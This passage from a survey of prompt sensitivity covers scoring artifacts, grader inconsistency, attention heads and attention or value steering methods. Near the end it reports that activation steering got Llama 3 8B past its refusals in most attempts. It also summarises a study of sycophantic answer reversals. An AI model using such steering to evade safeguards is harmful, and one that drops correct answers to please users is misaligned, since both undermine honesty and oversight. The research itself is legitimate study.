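The result is 0 for an unchanged interaction, 0.67 for one that halves, and 2 for any that changes sign. Across 50 open models, the average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with lower averages gave more consistent answers across templates.

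Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than their base versions.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their weights on every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them. This held even when the number of weights in use was similar.
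- Worked examples in the prompt lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example made the largest difference.

The templates in the main experiments differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, but Qin and colleagues found the same four factors when they tested paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks. Sclar and colleagues showed, though, that neither increasing model size nor instruction tuning removes the problem.

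All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, while interactions among many words remained the least stable. Some of that difference may come from the formula, which computes an interaction among k words by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ scores. If a new template changed each score by an independent random amount, a two-word interaction would typically change twice as much as a single score, and a ten-word interaction 32 times as much.

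The factors also fit several explanations. Worked examples could help by strengthening a shared task signal. For mixture-of-experts models, Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send tokens to different experts, which would mean the model uses different circuits for different wordings. Their measure can't distinguish these explanations, or show whether differences grow with depth, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

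## The view that much of the sensitivity lies in output format and scoring

Benchmarks record only a score, which can change when the model gives the same answer in a different form. Some of what researchers call prompt sensitivity might therefore come from scoring errors rather than from the change in the model's answer assumed in the explanations so far.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the most direct case for this view. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on questions from six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where a benchmark had a standard scoring rule, they scored the answers with that rule and also had another language model grade them.

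### Right answers that score as wrong

On multiple-choice tests, researchers often use log-likelihood scoring. They compare the probabilities the model gives each option as the next piece of text and count the most probable option as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything.

Scoring by the probabilities of the option letters can go wrong when a template asks for a full sentence. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose the right option is B and the model follows this instruction. It gives "I" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, "A" 0.015 (perhaps because many sentences begin with "A") and "B" 0.010. If allowed to continue, it would write "I have chosen option B". But the scorer compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so it takes A as the answer and marks the model wrong. Under a template that ends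 in "Answer:", the same model might give "B" a probability of 0.9 and be marked right, even though its answer would be B under both templates.

Open-ended questions have a similar problem when the scoring rule counts matching words. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the model gets 0.5 out of 1.

This also applies to larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its printed wording. In four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this change narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one.

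The same problem can affect research on how models work internally. Liu and Chu measured sensitivity as the change in the log-probability of the correct option's letter. A rewording that made the model begin with "The answer is" would sharply lower that log-probability, even if the model then gave the same letter.

### Grading by a language model

With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. An accuracy of 0.25 is what guessing among four options would produce, so under the worst template the scorer found no trace of what the model knew. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers against the reference answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (Hua and colleagues give the new range as 0.17, which is probably a misprint for 0.017. Across 12 templates, a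 range of 0.17 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.018, and its average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

Model rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that every template gives the same order:

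| Benchmark | Models compared | Standard rule | Language model as grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH benchmark is an exception because its standard scoring rule simplifies mathematical expressions and accepts equivalent ones. Scoring with this rule was already about as stable as scoring with the language model. The instability therefore comes from rules that are too rigid, and a well-designed rule can avoid it.

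To check the grader, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the grader's (a kappa of 0.92). The correctness of answers was also fairly stable across templates, which Hua and colleagues take as further support.

But the students' marks also show that some sensitivity is real. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on the difficult GPQA questions the share was 48%. Rigid scoring can't explain this, because people did the marking. Hua and colleagues' strongest figures are averages, which can hide such changes, as Sadrieh's results showed. Those figures show that benchmark scores are steadier than earlier work suggested, but not that individual answers are steady.

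### Shared judging, separate output branches

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked inside models for a similar split between a judgment and how the model expresses it. In their main example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5. When asked whether the sentences were similar, it answered "No". The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of the scale, but "No" is an odd answer for two sentences about the same scene.

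Feldhus and colleagues studied five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on five tasks: judging grammar, entailment, sentence similarity, the helpfulness of a response and the sentiment of a review. For each task, they traced one circuit that gives a rating from 1 to 5 and another that gives a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the parts unique to one circuit Task Formatters. Of the 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three were shared, nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

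Any two overlapping circuits can produce such a division, so the division alone is weak evidence. Feldhus and colleagues therefore ran several tests, most of them based on the model's expected rating:

EV = Σᵣ r · P(r)

A model that gives "4" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each has an expected rating of 4.5. The researchers measured faithfulness much as in the circuit studies described earlier. They restored the most important connections to their values from a prompt that should get the opposite rating, and checked how much of the gap in expected rating this recovered.

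In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the gap. By comparison, the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections. Random sets of connections recovered almost nothing. Recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and sentiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose slowly on entailment and peaked at about 40% on sentiment. Because this test covers the whole rating circuit, including its format-specific part, it shows that the circuit is small but not that it has two stages.

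**Removing the shared part.** To find out whether the shared part is specific to judging, Feldhus and colleagues set its heads and MLP layers to zero and tested the model's knowledge. They compared the damage with that from removing equally many random components:

| Model | Clinical knowledge before | Shared part removed | Random parts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
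| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

The separation between judging and knowledge clearly fails in Gemma-3-12B, where removing the shared part hurt knowledge far more than removing random parts did. In the other models, the shared part mattered no more to these questions than random components did, while disrupting its connections made the models' judgments collapse. This separation is modest. On simple fact completion, removing the shared part cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 5%, nearly as bad as the 3% after random removal. On the same test, Gemma-3-27B fell from 59% to 46%, compared with 62% after random removal, so its judging and recall also partly overlap.

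**Moving a judgment between formats.** The most direct test takes the shared part's activations from a rating prompt that the model answered with "5" and inserts them into a yes-or-no prompt whose answer should be "No". If the shared part carries a judgment that both formats can use, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. The model never answered "5", so the transferred judgment appeared in the yes-or-no format.

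The other models rarely behaved this way. Of the 24 combinations that Feldhus and colleagues tested, 16 flipped in fewer than half of the cases. On entailment, which has three labels, every model except Qwen2.5-7B flipped less than 5% of the time. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the output branches, which they think use the judgment only when it points clearly to one label. They acknowledge that the judgment might itself depend on the format. In their own results, a direction taken from a rating task could raise ratings on a different task, but a direction taken from yes-or-no prompts failed to raise ratings reliably even on the same task. That fits format dependence at least as well as it fits their explanation. The separation is therefore convincing in Qwen2.5-7B but uncertain in the other models.

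A simpler comparison supports the idea that the output step loses information. Feldhus and colleagues compared model ratings with human labels on three tasks in each of the five models, and the expected rating correlated better with the labels than the single most probable rating did in 14 of 15 cases. When only the most probable rating is used, two prompts might produce nearly the same probabilities but different ratings, for example if "3" and "4" have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 under one prompt and 0.49 and 0.51 under the other.

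Feldhus and colleagues also tested a smaller change than switching from a rating to a yes-or-no question. They reworded "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" as "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5" and retraced the circuits. At 200 connections, the circuits for the two wordings overlapped by 54% to 75% across two models and three tasks, about as much as circuits traced from two halves of the same data. When they also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence" to "Input", the overlap fell to between 42% and 56%. They didn't report whether the ratings changed, so a model's rating could have changed even when its circuit stayed nearly the same.

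### Graders that are sensitive to wording

Hua and colleagues propose grading by a language model as the solution, but Feldhus and colleagues found that such graders' judgments change with the format they are asked to answer in. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the graders had different tasks. Hua and colleagues' grader only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, which is much easier than rating quality on a scale.

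They also kept the grader's prompt fixed while they varied the tested model's prompt, so they couldn't detect the grader's sensitivity to wording. Their results suggest that the choice of grader may matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.005 across templates when GPT-4o-mini graded its answers, and 0.020 when Gemini graded its own.

A language model's grading can depend on the wording of the grading prompt even when the model has a correct answer to compare against. Subasic and colleagues had a language model compare four other models' answers to reading questions with the correct answers and score them from 1 to 5. They tried five phrasings of the grading prompt. The models' ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between phrasings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, but in one set of dialogues the ranking never changed. Each ranking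 used only 100 answers, and models with similar scores can easily swap places, so the 43.3% doesn't necessarily mean that individual grades changed much.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two graders to choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Switching to a second grading prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so wording may not be the whole cause.

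Subasic and colleagues suggest grading with several phrasings and keeping only the verdicts reached with more than half of them. On one set of dialogues, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.47 to 0.62. When they instead kept the items without a majority verdict and gave them their average grade, the correlation was only 0.51, so much of the gain came from dropping those items.

### Answers that do change

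Medical questions make it easier to tell a formatting failure from a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) asks a model to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a chronic cough and a barrel chest, and to answer in a particular data format. After the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but used the wrong field names, which a strict parser could have marked as an error. After the sentence structure changed, the model answered "pulmonary edema", which no scoring rule should accept. Alkaeed attributes this mistake to disrupted attention, but the metrics compare only the model's outputs, so they can't show that attention was the cause.

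*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed. The systems probably switched some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as models also do on reworded arithmetic problems. If a scorer had misread the answers instead, accuracy should have fallen, because a misread answer seldom counts as correct.

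In *PSF-Med* (2026), the share of answers that changed under paraphrase differed 11-fold across nine models that interpret medical images. Paraphrasing also affected the general-purpose models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Synonym swaps had the smallest effect, and switching between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding had the largest. Users also cannot rely on a model's confidence as a warning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters often stayed about as confident when a rewording changed their answer.

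Some behaviours are less fragile. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, it found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models chose the dog, or its counterpart in other prompts. But opposite changes on individual prompts could cancel out in the overall rate, as they did in the accuracy for the tissue images.

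### The size of the effect in recent models

The best recent figures come from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which tested 25 models used as graders on 880 items. It worded the same question in different ways, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The graders had to reply with one of a few fixed labels, so differences in the form of the answer can explain little of the disagreement between wordings.

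A grader may also contradict itself when it reads exactly the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore subtract its agreement with itself on an identical prompt from its agreement across two wordings. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time on an identical prompt and 73.6% of the time after a rewording, so the rewording cost 18 percentage points. The table gives this change for three recent graders, an older small one, and the average over all graders that were consistent enough to measure:

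| Grader | True or false | Coherence, 1 to 5 | More relevant passage | Better response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.0 | −18.0 | −3.6 | too few items |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −1.6 | −6.2 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | −4.4 | −7.2 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −11.4 | −33.2 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Average | −5.7 | −18.1 | −3.4 | −4.5 |

Rewording changes roughly 1 to 4 in 100 of the recent graders' verdicts beyond ordinary noise when they choose between two options, and 6 to 18 when they rate on a five-point scale. A finer scale offers more chances to disagree, but coherence still had the largest loss after Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scale to two values. Within a single model family, size didn't predict stability.

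The subtraction matters most for noisy graders. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its coherence rating on 28% of items after a rewording, but it also did so on 26% of items when the prompt stayed the same. Because its ratings agreed so little even without a rewording, the small difference is almost no evidence about the effect of wording, and Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude such cases from the average.

They didn't have independent raters confirm that their paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the loss could reflect slight differences in meaning. The figures also describe grading, and may not apply to models that answer questions or carry out tasks. Subasic and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.1 in a small comparison, but they measured how well it agreed with GPT-4o, not how much GPT-5.1's verdicts depend on wording.

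## What attention weights show, and what changing them does

Scoring errors explain only part of prompt sensitivity, since some answers do change with the wording. If attention is the cause, the attention weights should differ between the two wordings, and that difference should cause the change in the answer. Anyone who can run the model can easily check the first condition by printing its attention weights, but the second is much harder to check.

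Researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain before large language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that classified texts using a single attention layer. In a negative film review, the word "waste" got much of the attention, but the network's output stayed at 0.01 when they moved the attention to entirely different words. The weights also correlated only weakly with how much the output changed when they deleted a word. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from the trained network, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. On two datasets of news texts, a network forced to spread its attention evenly did almost as well as the original, so they considered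 those datasets useless for the debate. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

Prompt sensitivity raises the question of whether the change in attention weights between two wordings explains the change in the answer. This is narrower than asking whether the weights explain the whole answer. QK attribution can help show why a head's weights changed, but not whether that change affected the answer.

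### Separating weights from values

Suppose a rewording changes a head's weights from aⱼ to a′ⱼ and its values from vⱼ to v′ⱼ. Leaving out the output matrix, the head's output changes by

Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

The first sum is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old values, and the second is the effect of then changing the values under the new weights.

In a simple example, a head attends to two tokens, and each value is a single number, the amount it would add to the logit of the right answer. The weights change from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.5, 0.5), and the values from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). The weight effect is −0.23 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 = −0.23, and the value effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20. The two nearly cancel, so the output falls only from 0.73 to 0.70. A plot of the attention weights would show the first token losing almost a third of its attention, and a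 reader could easily blame that shift for a wrong answer that had another cause.

The split depends on which change comes first. If the values change first, under the old weights, they add 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.11, and the weight effect is then −0.14, so the total is still −0.03. One remedy is to average the two orders, which gives −0.18 for the weights and +0.15 for the values. These averages are called Shapley values.

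*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) points out that a large change in a head's keys or values need not produce a large response, because the effect of a key change depends on the query, and the effect of a value change depends on the token's attention weight. If the second token in the example had a weight of 0.01, the same change in its value would add only 0.004.

Real paraphrases raise two further problems. The formula pairs each token in one prompt with a token in the other, but a paraphrase often has a different number of tokens, so the researcher has to pair whole phrases or choose rewordings of equal length. The split also describes only one head at a time. If a head in layer 5 attends to different tokens, that may change a value in layer 20, which Elhage and colleagues would call V-composition. The change would then count as a value effect in layer 20 even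 though it started as a weight effect in layer 5.

### Patching weights and values separately

A few recent experiments make this split in working models. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) examines prompts that combine a skill, meaning instructions for a procedure, with retrieved text that partly conflicts with it. It compares a run on conflicting text with a run on supportive text, then repairs the conflicting run by inserting the attention weights from the supportive run, the values, or both. When all the relevant parts of the prompt were patched, inserting the values alone achieved 64.8% to 82.6% of the repair achieved by inserting both.

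*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) provides similar evidence, though it lists only a few example heads. In three of its four conditions, patching a head's output reproduced the effect better than patching its attention pattern. In one of these, the match was 0.88 for the output and 0.35 for the attention pattern, even though the head's attention had also shifted between two parts of the prompt. In the fourth, both patches had substantial effects.

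Attention weights mattered more in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which studied why examples in a prompt produce better function vectors. The paper patched queries and keys separately from values in all attention heads, averaged the results over the two patching orders, and attributed the improvement mainly to changes in where the heads attended.

So neither weights nor values dominate in general. In the retrieval experiment, the content of the text changed, so its values had to change too. A paraphrase keeps the content, which might leave the values more stable and give the weights a larger share of the effect. But none of these experiments compared two paraphrases, and replacing a word with a synonym also changes the value vector.

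### What a single head's attention can hide

Attention heads can compensate for one another, so testing them one at a time can make an important head look unimportant. Compensation can also make a harmless change in attention look like a fault. If an earlier head stops supplying information about a word, a later head may attend more to that word, which keeps the answer right.

Quirke compared the effects of removing attention heads alone and in groups. Quirke found the five heads whose removal did the most selective damage to a type of question, then removed all 31 combinations of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single head had the dominant effect on arithmetic questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd, depended on a group of five heads. A search for one faulty head could therefore succeed for Qwen's arithmetic questions but fail for Llama's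 digit questions.

A head can also change its attention for reasons unrelated to the question. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one. But when the tokenizer splits a year or a long word in two, such as "1" and "776" or "interpret" and "ability", the head also attends from the second piece to the first.

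The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and they account for most of the examples the researchers examined. A template with an extra line break, or a synonym that the tokenizer splits, would therefore change this head's attention whether or not the head contributed to the answer. Even a correct description of a behaviour can miss its limits. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years up to 1999 in the same way.

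Quirke's broader aim was to test claims about what heads do. The study distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

1. Removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
3. Putting the original activation back repairs the damage.
4. Moving the activation into another prompt makes the model do the task there.

Many studies rely on the first three tests. In the best-documented case, removing five heads from the Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats on questions about clock times, and by at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activation within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, but its activation failed the fourth test, as described earlier. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer, where it reads vectors that no other head has changed yet.

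Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five question types, and no head passed it cleanly. This means that a head can be necessary for an answer without containing the choice that made the answer right or wrong. The result doesn't prove that no head contains that choice. When Quirke trained a tiny model three times on addition and subtraction, the method found a transferable signal in only one of the three trained models.

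### Heads said to favour facts

Campregher and colleagues re-examined one such claim, that certain heads favour the true answer when the prompt states a false one. Rewording the opening "Redefine" didn't reverse the important heads' roles in GPT-2. The researchers also changed the sentence structure, and they strengthened two of the heads that favour the true answer by multiplying their attention to the false word.

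They tried three structures. The plain one states the fact directly. The second has the form "Consider X. It ...", and the third, "Many people know X. It ...". The table gives the share of 10,000 prompts on which GPT-2 produced the true answer:

| False statement | Sentence to complete | Unchanged | Attention × 5 | Attention × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
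| Consider | Plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| Many people know | Plain | 19.3% | 69.9% | 38.2% |
| Consider | Consider | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| Many people know | Many people know | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |

Even in the unchanged column, the model's answers depend on the wording. GPT-2 almost always copied the false word when the two sentences had the same structure, but gave the true answer about a fifth of the time when a plain sentence followed one with a different structure. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences make it clearer that the model should copy. Strengthening the two heads helped under every wording, but the best factor depended on the wording. Multiplying by 100 brought true answers below 1% under every wording, because the model began to produce other words. Strengthening random heads by factors up to 10 mostly left the model repeating the false word.

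The heads evidently suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false words, so strengthening them helps only when the word to be copied is wrong. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, strengthening the same heads made the true answer less common. GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10.

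The dataset also made GPT-2 seem better at recalling facts than it is, because the subject's name contains the true answer in 62% of the prompts. At a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and on 23% of the others.

A head's role can reverse depending on the subject matter. One head in Pythia-6.9B supported the false answer when the answer was a location, but the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so anyone looking only at averages would have missed it.

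The intervention also changes attention in a way that no paraphrase could. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the weight after the softmax without rescaling the others, so a factor of 10 turned a weight of 0.3 into 3, even though no attention head can produce a weight above 1. Multiplying the weight has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying the token's value vector by the same factor, so the experiment can't distinguish a change in attention from a change in what the head copies.

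### Three ways to raise attention to an instruction

Other researchers change attention to make models more obedient. Three methods share the same basic step, which adds a constant to some of the attention scores before the softmax:

- **PASTA**, from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, adds log 0.01, or about −4.6, to the score of every token outside the part that the user wants to emphasise. It does this only in selected heads.
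- **SpotLight**, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, sets a target for the instruction's share of attention. If the share is below the target, it adds log(target/share) to the instruction's scores. It does this in every head.
- **InstABoost**, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant B to the instruction's scores in every head, which multiplies their weight by e^B before rescaling.

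The rules treat heads very differently. The table shows what happens to the instruction's share of attention in three heads that start from different levels, with a target of 0.1 for SpotLight and e^B = 5 for InstABoost:

| Share before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

SpotLight leaves a head unchanged if it already attends to the instruction, but if the head attends to it very little, SpotLight raises the instruction's share of that head's attention to 9%. This may disrupt something else the head was doing that contributes to the answer. InstABoost hardly affects such a head. PASTA makes the largest change, so its results depend heavily on which heads it steers. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues steer each head separately on up to 1,000 examples from each of several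 tasks, then keep the heads that improve results on every task. For LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best.

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B by giving it short biographies and asking for each person's occupation in JSON, a data format. PASTA raised the share of answers that were valid JSON from 60% to 97%. Emphasising the instruction in the prompt text instead lowered the share to 19% with asterisks and 5% with quotation marks.

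Valid JSON could still contain the wrong occupation. In GPT-J, an older model, PASTA raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The model evidently followed the formatting instruction more closely but made less use of the text it was meant to read.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using IFEval, a benchmark of simple checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%. It didn't help with instructions to be supportive or helpful.

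They also told models to refuse harmful requests, then gave them both harmful requests and harmless questions in alarming language, such as how to "blow up" on social media. With a higher SpotLight target, models refused more of both. PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless question.

Steering a single head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, had erratic effects on Llama 3.1 8B and often made it perform worse than no steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor take this to suggest that information about instructions is spread across the model. These results would be hard to explain if one misdirected head caused the model's failures to follow instructions.

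**Results for InstABoost.** Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The figures are average success rates:

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressing an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Adopting an AI persona | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Answering questions | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

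Steering helped most when the instruction concerned style. Question answering was the task most similar to the benchmarks that measure prompt sensitivity, and there InstABoost left accuracy unchanged while the other two methods lowered it. Steering can also have side effects. When a model under strong SpotLight steering was told to sound sad and asked to define art, it described its own deep sadness and didn't define art.

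Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model in which each piece of text is a rule. Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply. To override the instructions, the competing text then needs roughly

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

times as much influence as before. With one instruction rule, four competing rules and e^B = 5, that is 9/5, or 1.8 times. But the weight of each competing rule falls by the same factor, from 1/5 to 1/9, and some of those rules may come from the question that the model is supposed to answer.

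### Editing values

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes V-Steer, a method that changes the value vectors and leaves the attention weights as they are. V-Steer is for prompts in which a user's instruction conflicts with a higher-priority system instruction, for example when the system message asks for English and the user asks for French.

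V-Steer runs the model on the prompt and finds the token the model would produce next. For each head, it then computes how much the system instruction and the user's instruction each contributed to that token's logit. If the user's instruction contributed more, V-Steer multiplies the head's values at the system instruction by 3.5 and those at the user's instruction by 0.25. It makes these edits once, in the model's stored values, so the model generates text at almost its normal speed. In the same test, attention steering was 2.4 times slower than no steering.

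Zeng and colleagues also prefer editing values because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so changing some weights changes the others. Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the system instruction, 0.6 to the user's instruction and 0.3 to the rest of the prompt. V-Steer changes their contributions as if the weights were 0.35, 0.15 and 0.3. Attention steering with the same factors rescales the weights to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, which gives the rest of the prompt an unintended increase in influence.

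When the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 7% to 11% of the time without steering and 79% to 86% with V-Steer. Attention steering reached 58% to 79% and was worse than V-Steer in every setting. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message brought the rate to only 11% to 18%, and barely changed which heads favoured the user's instruction.

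V-Steer's side effects depend on how much of the prompt it suppresses. A simple version that suppresses the whole user message lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU benchmark from 66.1% to 57.6%, since the questions are in that message. With milder suppression, MMLU fell by only 1.9 points, and the model still followed the system message 61% of the time. Editing every head instead of only the selected ones raised the share of repetitive, degenerate outputs from 0.02% to 0.29%.

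V-Steer's advantage over attention steering doesn't show that the values were at fault. A head's output depends on the product of weight and value, so multiplying the value can make up for a weight that is too small. Zeng and colleagues show a typical failure in which attention is concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. They corrected what may well have been an attention problem by editing values.

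### Heads linked to sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a familiar failure in which a model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and switches to a wrong answer. Gemma-3-4B did this with 41% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B with 52%.

Genadi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise these reversals from activations in different parts of the model. They then pushed the activations away from the direction each classifier had found. Doing this to the outputs of selected attention heads reduced the reversal rate to 34% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. In Gemma's residual stream, a classifier was right 99.6% of the time, but pushing activations away from its direction left the rate at 41%.

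For comparison, random pushes to the heads raised the rate to 45% in Gemma but lowered it to 43% in Llama, so part of Llama's improvement may have been unrelated to the direction.

In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate classifiers attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate ones spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing the influence of the doubt. But they steered the heads' outputs and never changed the attention weights, and they describe the attention patterns as a correlation. The doubt and the apology are also the last parts of the conversation before the new answer, so heads that attend mostly to recent text would show much the same pattern.

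### What successful steering says about the cause

In one experiment, PASTA nearly eliminated the effect of rewording a question. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B prompts that stated an old fact, then a new one that replaced it, then a question. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model favoured the new fact 87% of the time on the original questions but only 50% of the time on rephrased ones. When PASTA emphasised the new fact, using heads chosen on other tasks, the model favoured it 99% of the time on both.

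This result could occur even if rephrasing the question had left attention to the new fact unchanged. Suppose the model answers correctly only if a later layer receives an input of at least 0.4. Under the original wording, a head supplies a weight of 0.6 times a value of 1, which is 0.6. Under the new wording, the weight is still 0.6 but the value is only 0.5, so the head supplies 0.3 and the model fails. Raising the weight to 0.9 increases the input to 0.45 and corrects the answer, even though the failure was caused by the smaller value.

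Guardieiro and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which they tried to get Llama 3 8B Instruct past its refusals. Written instructions never succeeded, and InstABoost succeeded 59% of the time. Random steering of the model's activations succeeded 83% of the time, more often than any other method. The model did not refuse because it lacked a random vector, so a method's success in overcoming refusals doesn't show what caused them.

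The size of an intervention helps indicate whether it could plausibly be reversing a natural fault. PASTA changes relative scores by 4.6. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" changed them by slightly less, 4.3, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that swap altered the meaning of the text. If the only fault were a small shift caused by a paraphrase, a much smaller correction should be enough. SpotLight's corrections can be that small. If a head gives the instruction 5% of its attention, a target of 10% adds only 0.7 to the scores. But SpotLight corrects every head below its target, including heads that the wording never affected, so its success doesn't show which heads, if any, had gone wrong.

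## Where in the network a reworded prompt first goes wrong

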